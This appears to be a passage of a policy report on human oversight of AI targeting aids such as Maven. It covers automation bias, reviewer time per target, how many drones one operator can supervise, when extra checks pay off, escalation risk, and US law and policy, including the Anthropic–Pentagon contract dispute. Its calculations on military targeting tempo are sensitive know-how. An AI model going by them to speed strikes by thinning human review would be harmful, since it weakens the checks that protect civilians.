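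Adding an explanation to the recommendation is a less dependable way to help people catch errors. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. A reviewer shown "Launcher, 94% confidence" also needs something to check it against, such as a link to yesterday's image.

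The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes evidence that automation bias varies with accountability, which is the basis for requiring reviewers to give a written reason. A reviewer who has to defend a decision later may check the recommendation more carefully. But if the form appears after the recommendation, the reviewer can copy the software's reason. A better form would ask for one piece of evidence that did not come from the software, and for the fact that would most change the reviewer's mind.

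A minimum review time stops reviewers from clicking straight through a list, but they can spend a required 60 seconds looking at the same label without thinking about it. The 20-second checks reported in Gaza have the same weakness, although Kahn and colleagues think that account is probably wrong. A minimum time is more useful when reviewers have to open the source files during it.

Training probably helps, given the cadets' results, although a brief introduction to AI might do harm. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI changed their answers more often than those with almost none. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and trained nobody, so this result suggests a risk but doesn't prove it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also warns that the interfaces of Airbus and Boeing airliners contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. CSET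 recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Such a standard could require reviewers to find real mistakes the system has made, instead of passing a quiz on how AI works.

Supervisors can plant false targets so that reviewers see errors more often. If they added two to each day's list, the reviewer who meets a real mistake every four days would meet more than two errors a day. The finding that people check better when an aid's accuracy varies gives this approach some support. The planted errors should resemble likely real ones, such as an outdated entry for a building that is now a school. Supervisors also need a reliable way to remove the false targets before the list reaches a unit that could attack.

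Planted targets also measure a reviewer's performance, but only if there are enough of them. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 scores 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. At two planted targets a day, one reviewer would need 100 working days to see 200, so a commander may have to judge a team's combined results first.

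Refusal rates are easier to collect, but they can mislead because they don't show whether the refused targets were wrong. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 30 of these and mistakenly refuses 19 good targets, making 49 refusals in all. A careless reviewer who refuses 49 at random would catch only about two or three of the wrong ones. Both have a refusal rate of 4.9%, but testing them with planted targets would quickly show the difference.

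## What human checks cost in time, and when they are worth it

Careful checks take time, and a force that strikes hundreds of targets a day may have only minutes for each. Whether a check is worth the delay depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do and how soon the target will leave.

### How fast targeting has become

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped to develop the software. Soldiers practise the whole targeting process, from finding possible targets to firing live rounds at mock ones. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war.

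The figure is a hundredfold saving in people, not a hundredfold gain in speed. Probasco left out details of how the Army uses Maven because the system is still in operation, so outsiders cannot tell what "performance" covered or how many mistakes either cell made. An exercise against practice targets is also easier than a war. Army leaders nevertheless hope to use Maven to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions either to strike or to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people, each person would have to make one every 72 seconds.

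CSIS describes the total of more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That averages about 342 a day, within the range of 300 to 500 a day that *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) gives for the campaign after three weeks.

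These totals do not show how much of the increase in strikes came from software, because a large air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range on the first day. An unnamed official quoted in a book on Maven credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, but the strike totals cannot confirm that either.

### Minutes per target

The real number of reviewers is not public, so this example assumes ten on duty around the clock, which would take about 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Together, the ten have 14,400 minutes a day. The table shows how long they could spend on each target at the paces above.

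| Pace | One reviewer for each target | Two reviewers who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes each |
| 342 a day, the average over 38 days | 42 minutes | 21 minutes each |
| 1,000 an hour, the Army's aim | 36 seconds | 18 seconds each |

The actual times would be shorter, since reviewers need breaks and spend time on targets they reject. If they reject one in five, they have to review 1,250 targets to approve 1,000, which leaves 11.5 minutes per review.

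The first-day figure can also make review look hastier than it was, because staff had prepared many of those targets earlier. If the same ten reviewers had spread their work on 1,000 targets over the 30 days before the war, they would have had more than seven hours for each. A thousand strikes in a day therefore doesn't prove that review was hasty. But the Minab strike showed that long preparation helps only if somebody uses the time to recheck the targets.

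Reviewers also have less time per target at peak times than on average. If 30 mobile launchers appear within the same ten minutes, the ten reviewers have just over three minutes for each, even if the rest of the day is quiet.

### How many weapons one person can supervise

People who oversee several drones or missiles at once face a similar limit. A simple formula gives the largest number that one person can handle:

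N/(I + W) + 1

N is the time a weapon can be left alone, I is the time each intervention takes, and W is the time the weapon waits for attention. Suppose an operator is supervising drones for which N is 9 minutes, I is 1 minute and W is zero. After spending a minute on the first drone, the operator has nine minutes to help nine others before the first needs attention again, so one operator can handle at most 10 drones. If each drone has to wait a minute, the limit falls to 5.5.

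In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added the waiting time to an older formula for ground robots. They treat the result as an upper limit. In the first example, the operator is busy every minute of the mission, but Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the operator within that limit would reduce the 10 drones to 7.

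They also ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. A drone's wait averaged 82 seconds when the operator was working out what to do, 35 seconds when another drone came first, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

Including the waits lowered the predicted limit by between 36% and 67%. The smallest reduction, 36%, came from a version in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version warned of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. In the harder sessions, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is tentative.

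The formula measures how well the drones keep working, so it leaves out the danger of inattention in veto mode. An operator who overlooks a drone for four minutes would miss the entire 30-second window for objecting.

Cummings and Guerlain studied a task closer to the Tomahawk operator's job. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent targets while monitoring 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and understanding of the situation were significantly worse. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) take 12 as the number of missiles one person could control when the missiles flew and navigated by themselves. They report an estimate of five for drones attacking air defences.

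How much an operator has to decide matters as much as the number of vehicles. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could monitor the technical condition of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. The 2007 review also describes an experiment with up to eight combat drones in which operators grew used to accepting the software's "usually correct proposals" and, under higher automation, destroyed more objects that were not targets. An operator may therefore seem able to handle more drones only because they check each proposal less.

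#### Commanding a swarm

OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested much larger numbers of small robots, working as swarms in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, their team's two trained commanders took turns directing drones and ground vehicles through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload from physical measurements, and 3.2% of its 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

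The commanders could handle so many robots because they rarely dealt with them one by one. They ordered a group to watch a building or seal off an area, and a program chose suitable vehicles nearby. The robots planned their own routes and swapped places when batteries ran low. In the formula, N was long and one intervention served many vehicles.

Recognising a target, however, was much easier than in war. Printed markers stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots' software looked up each marker's meaning in a table, so no robot had to distinguish a farmer from a fighter. The trial is good evidence that one person can send 100 robots around a town, but weak evidence that they can judge 100 attacks, which would take an hour and 40 minutes at one minute per decision.

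Another OFFSET system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), could help with such judgments. Its map shows areas in full colour when a robot's camera has just seen them, then fades them to magenta over 20 minutes, so an officer approving a strike could quickly see how old the information was. The operator gives an order by drawing a symbol on the map, and cancels the order and all the tasks that follow from it by scribbling over the symbol. But a cancellation cannot stop a robot that does not receive it, and the display marks any robot that has been silent for seven seconds as out of contact.

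In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for software to command mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement describes commanders giving orders in plain language, stating the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities (DIU, 2026). At present, each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense. The contest has five phases, which begin with software alone and eventually cover everything from "launch to termination" (DroneDJ, 2026).

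OpenAI joined two of the competing companies, but people familiar with the plan said its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no targeting authority (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). By November the department was presenting the programme as a way for one operator to direct vehicles "across multiple domains" (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

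How software translates a plain-language order can affect who gets hurt. "Clear the road by noon" could mean moving the vehicles on it or destroying them. The software could repeat its interpretation to the operator before acting, which would take seconds. Plain-language orders should make each intervention shorter, but they do little to help an operator notice that a drone needs attention. Delay in noticing was the largest source of delay in the 2008 experiment.

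### When one more check is worth the delay

An extra check prevents some wrong strikes, but it also rejects some valid targets and gives others time to leave. A short calculation compares these effects. It uses seven quantities:

- *e* is the share of proposed targets that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of wrong targets that the check catches.
- *f* is the share of valid targets that it rejects by mistake.
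- *H* is the harm done by a wrong strike.
- *V* is the value of a valid strike.
- *t* is the delay.
- *T* is the average time a target stays where it is.

For each proposed target, the check prevents harm worth *e* × *c* × *H* on average. Its cost falls on the valid targets, which make up a share of 1 − *e*. Of these, 1 − *f* pass the check. If a target is equally likely to leave at any minute, the chance that it is still there after the delay is e^(−*t*/*T*), where the upright e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The check therefore pays when

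*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *V* × [1 − (1 − *f*) × e^(−*t*/*T*)]

In an invented example, 5% of proposed targets are wrong, and a human check catches 60% of those but mistakenly rejects 2% of the valid ones. If the check takes 5 minutes and targets stay for 20 minutes on average, delay and mistaken rejections together prevent about 24% of valid strikes. The check is then worthwhile only if a wrong strike does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a valid strike does good. For a fixed building, the delay prevents no valid strikes, so the threshold falls to about 0.6.

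The table gives the threshold, as a multiple of *V*, for other delays.

| Delay | Targets stay 20 minutes on average | Targets stay 2 hours on average | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 15 minutes | 17 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 13 | 0.6 |

An hour's check of a building is thus much easier to justify than a five-minute check of a mobile launcher. The launcher check can still be worth the time, because a commander could easily judge the harm of mistakenly hitting a bus with 30 passengers to be more than 7.5 times the value of destroying one launcher. The judgment would be harder if the launcher were about to fire at a town, because *V* would then include the lives that a valid strike would save.

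A faster check helps less if it also catches fewer errors. For the same launchers, a five-minute check that catches 60% of errors is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a valid one does good. A one-minute check that catches only 20% lowers that threshold only to 6.4. If the harm is ten times the good, the five-minute check brings about twice the net benefit of the one-minute check.

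The result also depends on how often the software proposes wrong targets. If its error rate falls to 1%, the five-minute threshold for launchers rises from 7.5 to about 39. A commander who relies on that argument needs good evidence that the rate is 1%. The error rate measured on a test range may be far lower than the rate in a town where the enemy uses civilian vans.

Some of the assumptions make checks look less worthwhile than they are. If the force can later find and strike half of the launchers that leave during a check, the threshold falls from 7.5 to 4.1. Wrong targets also leave during the check, which saves some civilians even when the reviewer misses the mistake. Counting that effect alone would lower the threshold from 7.5 to about 6.5.

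The law sets a firmer limit on the calculation, since a force may not simply trade the protection of civilians for a faster campaign. A commander may not attack people known to be civilians, however high *V* is, and must take feasible precautions to verify a target. The calculation suits the narrower decision of whether to add another check to those the law already requires. It can also help a commander place a limited number of reviewers where they prevent the most harm.

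### Does speed win wars?

According to Pigman's summary, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that a system that cuts the time between detection and strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's drone warfare group, wants greater speed and tempo "to overwhelm our adversaries". They have a point when targets are mobile. A force that takes 20 minutes to approve an attack will rarely hit a launcher that moves every 10 minutes, and an air defence crew may have only seconds to respond.

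However, human approval is often only a small part of the delay. In a hypothetical 100-minute cycle, staff spend 60 minutes collecting data and 10 checking the target, and the aircraft takes 30 to arrive. Dropping the check would let the force complete about 11% more cycles in the same time. Halving the data collection time would allow about 43% more and keep the check.

Data remain a problem even in the exercises that produced Maven's best results. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a recent Scarlet Dragon exercise exposed several problems in moving data to and from TITAN, a new Army ground system for combining intelligence. Computing power can also run short. During the Iran war, use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) a day. Stanley said his "biggest fear" was whether the department could keep up with demand.

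Communications and physical space limited the OFFSET swarms. The robots needed a clear line to a base station and periodically lost contact. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes a more basic problem. The programme aimed to launch 250 vehicles from a small area, where they could block one another, and faster human approval would not have prevented this.

Munitions can run out too. A hypothetical force with 5,000 suitable missiles that fires two at each target would run out in two and a half days if it struck 1,000 targets a day. When aircraft or missiles are the limit, approving more targets only lengthens the queue. If staff approve 1,000 targets a day and crews can strike 400, the other 600 wait, and reviewers can use that time to check them again without slowing the strikes.

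This reply to Karp gets weaker as the other stages get faster. If software cuts data collection to 5 minutes and an armed drone is already 5 minutes away, the 10-minute check takes up half of a 20-minute cycle, and dropping it would double the pace. Speeding up the other stages therefore increases the pressure to shorten human review, even if the review takes no longer than before.

#### When both sides react quickly

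Speed can also let a mistake escalate further before governments can stop it. Suppose a faulty sensor leads one force to launch a strike, each side answers every attack with one 1.5 times as large, and the two governments need an hour to reach each other and agree to stop. If each response takes 30 minutes, there are two responses in that hour, and the last is 2.25 times the size of the first strike. If each takes 5 minutes, there are 12, and the last is about 130 times the size of the first strike.

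The numbers are invented, and real governments would not follow such a fixed pattern. They might hold back after the first exchange, or their response might be slow but very large. But the example shows why a check whose delay looks harmful in a single engagement can be valuable when two forces are responding to each other. It gives people time to find the faulty sensor and tell the other side. A force that expects to lose its launchers within minutes also has a reason to use them first, so the prospect of faster attacks can make a crisis more dangerous before anyone has fired.

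Shooting down an incoming missile carries less of this risk than striking the base it came from, and successful defence may reduce the pressure to retaliate. A commander could therefore allow quick interception but still require a person to approve any strike on the other side's territory, even when the software has a target ready.

### Saving time without dropping checks

Moving the review earlier saves the most time for fixed targets, but approvals can become outdated. If 0.2% of sites change their use each month, about 12 in a list of 1,000 will have changed after six months. A second check against a recent image can catch some of these changes. At one minute per site, ten reviewers splitting the list would finish in 100 minutes.

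For mobile targets, staff can sometimes do the check while the aircraft is on its way. If the aircraft needs 12 minutes to get within range, a five-minute review during the approach adds no delay, and the threshold in the earlier calculation falls from 7.5 to about 0.6. This works only if the reviewer can still reach the crew and the crew will turn back if it receives no approval.

#### Sorting by risk

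Reviewers can also give more time to the targets where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 800 of the day's 1,000 targets are isolated military sites and 200 are in towns. If the ten reviewers spend 5 minutes on each isolated site, they have 52 minutes for each target in a town, compared with 14.4 minutes if they divide their time equally among all the targets.

Targets have to be sorted by risk before they are reviewed, and outdated data can cause errors in the sorting. A program that relied on the old entry for Minab might have treated the school as part of a military base. The sorting therefore needs separate, current information, and a site with old or missing data should count as high-risk.

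Staff could also guard against sorting errors by moving a random sample of the "low-risk" sites to the longer review. If they moved 40 of the 800, reviewers would still have 44 minutes for each of the 240 targets in that review. If eight of the 800 were wrong targets, the sample would include at least one of them about a third of the time. That is poor protection on a single day, but over five similar days the chance rises to about 87%. Finding even one would give the commander reason to examine how the sorting went wrong.

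#### Approving groups

Grouping vehicles helps people direct them. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones fairly manageable and more than six harder, partly because the drones' tasks affected one another. The number of pairs that could interfere with each other rises from 3 with three drones to 15 with six. Software that combined the drones into teams let people manage each team's behaviour instead of every aircraft.

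Approving a group of targets is riskier, because the person has to be right about every member. It makes sense for 20 armoured vehicles travelling together in open desert, where the same evidence covers them all. A reviewer might spend an hour on that evidence and two minutes on each vehicle, which would take 100 minutes. Reviewing the vehicles separately, at 14.4 minutes each, would take 288. Group approval makes much less sense for 20 buildings that software has labelled "command post", since each may have different people inside.

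Group approval also changes the pattern of mistakes. If each of 20 targets has a separate 5% chance of being wrong, one will be wrong on average. If all 20 depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the average is still one, but either none or all 20 will be wrong. The approval form should state the shared assumption, and the reviewer should be able to remove one target without rejecting the whole group.

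#### Adding reviewers

Doubling the reviewers from 10 to 20 lets one person spend 28.8 minutes on each target, or two people spend 14.4 minutes each. If two people review the same target, they should work from different evidence. New reviewers need training and access to the files, so a force cannot simply call them in on the first day of a war.

The savings reported from Scarlet Dragon suggest that a force might find reviewers among the staff its software frees from other work. If software really lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, it frees about 1,980. Retraining 5% of them would put 33 more reviewers on duty on each of three shifts. At 1,000 targets a day, the added reviewers alone could spend 47 minutes on each target. The comparison between the 20-person and 2,000-person cells is rough, but it weakens the claim that a force using such software lacks the staff for careful review.

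#### Shifting authority during the assessment

A team could also save time by letting AI take over more of a judgment as confidence grows, and handing it back to people when conditions get worse. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated this for a proportionality assessment, which weighs expected harm to civilians against expected military advantage. In their invented case, a cyberattack would disable air defences in a coastal city for an hour but could cut hospital data links.

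The model tracks human expertise, the AI's competence, trust, shared understanding, mental workload and the authority given to the AI. That authority rises with trust and shared understanding and falls with uncertainty about the surroundings. For roughly the first half-hour, people and AI learn from each other and the score for expected military advantage stays slightly positive. Trust then collapses, the AI quickly loses its authority, and the score drops below zero. The score is positive for only 44% of the window, so the team must delay the attack, abandon it or plan it again.

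Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and the strength of each effect, and no officers or working AI took part. Some of the outcome follows from those choices. The model makes military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so taking authority away lowers the advantage. In a real assessment, having a person take over the calculation might delay the attack, but it would not reduce the value of disabling an air defence network.

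With the chosen values, uncertainty at first only cancels out the contribution from shared understanding, and the AI's authority keeps growing because people trust it. Nothing restrains that authority until trust has collapsed, when much of the hour has gone. A commander could instead set the time of the handover in advance, for example by having people take back the assessment after 20 minutes if the risk to the hospital is still unclear. They would then have 40 minutes to check the data links, change the plan or call off the attack.

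## What law and policy require

The law of armed conflict requires people to make certain judgments about every attack, so a commander cannot decide on human checks only by weighing delay against harm. The law does not specify when people must make these judgments. Governments have tried to settle more of the detail through military policy, contracts with software companies and talks at the United Nations (UN).

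### The law of armed conflict

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions contains the most detailed treaty rules on attacks. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds all states. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objects. Under proportionality, they may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect. The duty of precautions falls on the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is military, and must call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

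The Pentagon's law of war manual explains that the rules on attacks place obligations on people, not weapons. Software can estimate civilian deaths, but a commander who relies on that estimate is still responsible for the decision.

No article requires a person to approve each target, or to do so at a given time. An officer who checks a fuel depot on Monday and a pilot who bombs it on Tuesday both have legal duties. If a munition searches for tanks by itself, the person who launches it may be the last to make a decision. That person has to judge the likely harm around any tank the munition might find.

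How many strikes one judgment can cover depends partly on what counts as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no limit on their duration or on the number of weapons. If launching ten munitions over a district is one attack, a single judgment might cover all ten, but if each munition's dive is a separate attack, the case for judging each one separately is much stronger. The Protocol bans bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, though, so it is unclear whether the ban applies when an officer approves precise strikes on 20 buildings as a group.

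The duty to call off an attack matters only while somebody can still act on new information, and it doesn't oblige states to build weapons they can recall. When a force launches a weapon it cannot contact, nobody can carry out that duty during the flight, so the checks before launch have to be correspondingly better.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. An air defence crew with seven seconds can verify far less than a staff with three days. Software can also make more checks feasible. If a program can compare old and new images of a building in a minute, a commander will find it hard to argue that they had no time to check whether the building had become a school.

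These duties apply however the target was found, so they indirectly cover decision-support systems. People must verify a target proposed by Maven just as they would one proposed by an analyst. The Protocol separately requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs such a review.

### Directive 3000.09

US forces must also follow Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". US officials have described the word as deliberately flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon.

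In the American view, a person can exercise judgment over a weapon without controlling it manually. For example, an officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic because missiles are approaching has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves each burst. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop.

US Defense Department policy requires senior officials to approve certain weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. A similar group reviews the weapon again before forces receive it. They consider whether it is lawful, how it performed in realistic tests, and whether it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or ask an operator for further input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive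 the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

The table applies the 2023 version to five types of system.

| System | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finishes an attack on the truck its pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it cannot choose a new target after losing its link |
| A gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
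| A jammer that selects and disrupts enemy radars without lethal or physical force | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| A munition that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Software that proposes targets | Not a weapon system | No, because the directive does not apply |

The exemption for defensive weapons reflects the short time available for decisions in air defence. It covers only weapons that attack objects, so a sentry gun that fired automatically at people would need the full review.

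The directive mainly governs design and testing. Officials approve a munition before anyone knows where it will be used. Whoever later authorises its use or operates it must use "appropriate care" and follow the law and the rules of engagement, but the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for what the operator must be able to see.

The 2023 version was still the basis for debate in the summer of 2026. In July, Tan argued that its definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. By then a Senate committee had proposed turning the 2023 version's review process into law.

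### Orders to speed up and a bill with conditions

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI. One of its projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also directed the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June, President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

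The strategy and the order concern how quickly forces adopt AI at every stage, including decision support. Neither removes a commander's legal duties, but they could affect human checks, because an office under pressure to deliver software quickly has less time to find out how users behave when the software is wrong.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would set conditions on this expansion. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It would also require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

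The committee's draft is more specific than the directive. It would require systems to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. Systems would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each selected target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

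The records could be especially useful because investigators could use them after a strike like the one in Minab to see what the software had recommended and why. Investigators could also use them to check claims about drones that fly without a link. Records help with assessment and later decisions, but they cannot by themselves stop a mistaken attack.

The requirement for a way to intervene is harder to apply to a weapon that loses contact. A munition might have a working abort command that can no longer reach it. That munition passes if the rule requires only that designers include the command, but many weapons built to work through jamming would fail if somebody must be able to use the command throughout the flight. A timer that destroys the munition might count as a fail-safe, but it would not give anyone manual control.

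The proposal relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. These tests take time and people, so approving both the new duties and the cut could weaken a strict standard.

The wording, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, came mainly from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it would probably apply to at least some decision-support systems.

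None of this is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). That month the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust limits in the final version. The 8 December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) still had to pass. The committee's conditions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers approve and the President signs.

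### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress debated general rules, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over limits written into a contract. In July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic said its models' military uses included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

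Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post summarising the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using its model, Claude, in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

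#### The reasons on each side

In a statement on the day of the refusal, Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and that using it this way would endanger both American troops and civilians. He did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be needed for defence. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI can assemble scattered data, much of which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of a person's life.

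The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected that a private company wanted to decide how the armed forces could use a tool they had bought. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that military authority belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, made a similar case in a brief. Its lawyer Joel Thayer said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

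Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been closer on what the Pentagon would do in practice than on who should decide. But Anthropic's contract was stricter than US policy. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon can be lawful and pass the directive's senior review, so the wording "any lawful use" would have allowed the Pentagon to put Claude in one.

The government's argument is strongest when a supplier could interfere during an operation, because a commander cannot base a plan on software that might stop working if its maker disapproves of the mission. The argument is weaker against a limit that both sides agreed to beforehand, since the commander then knows what the tool is for and can use another one for other tasks. The argument for leaving such decisions to elected officials does not depend on the risk of interference. Critics of the contract limits could accept all of Amodei's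 technical case and still want Congress to set the rule.

The disputed terms concerned how the Pentagon could use a model, so they would have taken effect well before any attack. They did not prevent the Pentagon from using Claude in Maven to help prepare a strike for a person to approve.

#### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. The California case also covered orders for all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and for defence contractors to stop doing any business with it, even non-military business. The judge called the record behind these actions "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that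 the judge found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and the supply chain risk designation was unlawful retaliation.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work.

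On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility, and that the company did not get the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

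The litigation concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, and whichever side wins, the courts are unlikely to decide how much human control a weapon needs.

### "Meaningful human control" and its rivals

Diplomats have argued for years over how to describe the human role. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" addresses the possibility that a person might press a button with no real information or choice.

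In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A munition that dives at a tank despite a school bus stopped beside it fails this condition if the bus ought to have changed the decision. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. An officer who approves a target without knowing that the software never checks for outdated entries would probably fail this condition.

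This account does not require a person to approve every shot. Nor is approving a target enough, because someone could do so without understanding the system. The account is hard to turn into a test that an inspector could apply to a new missile.

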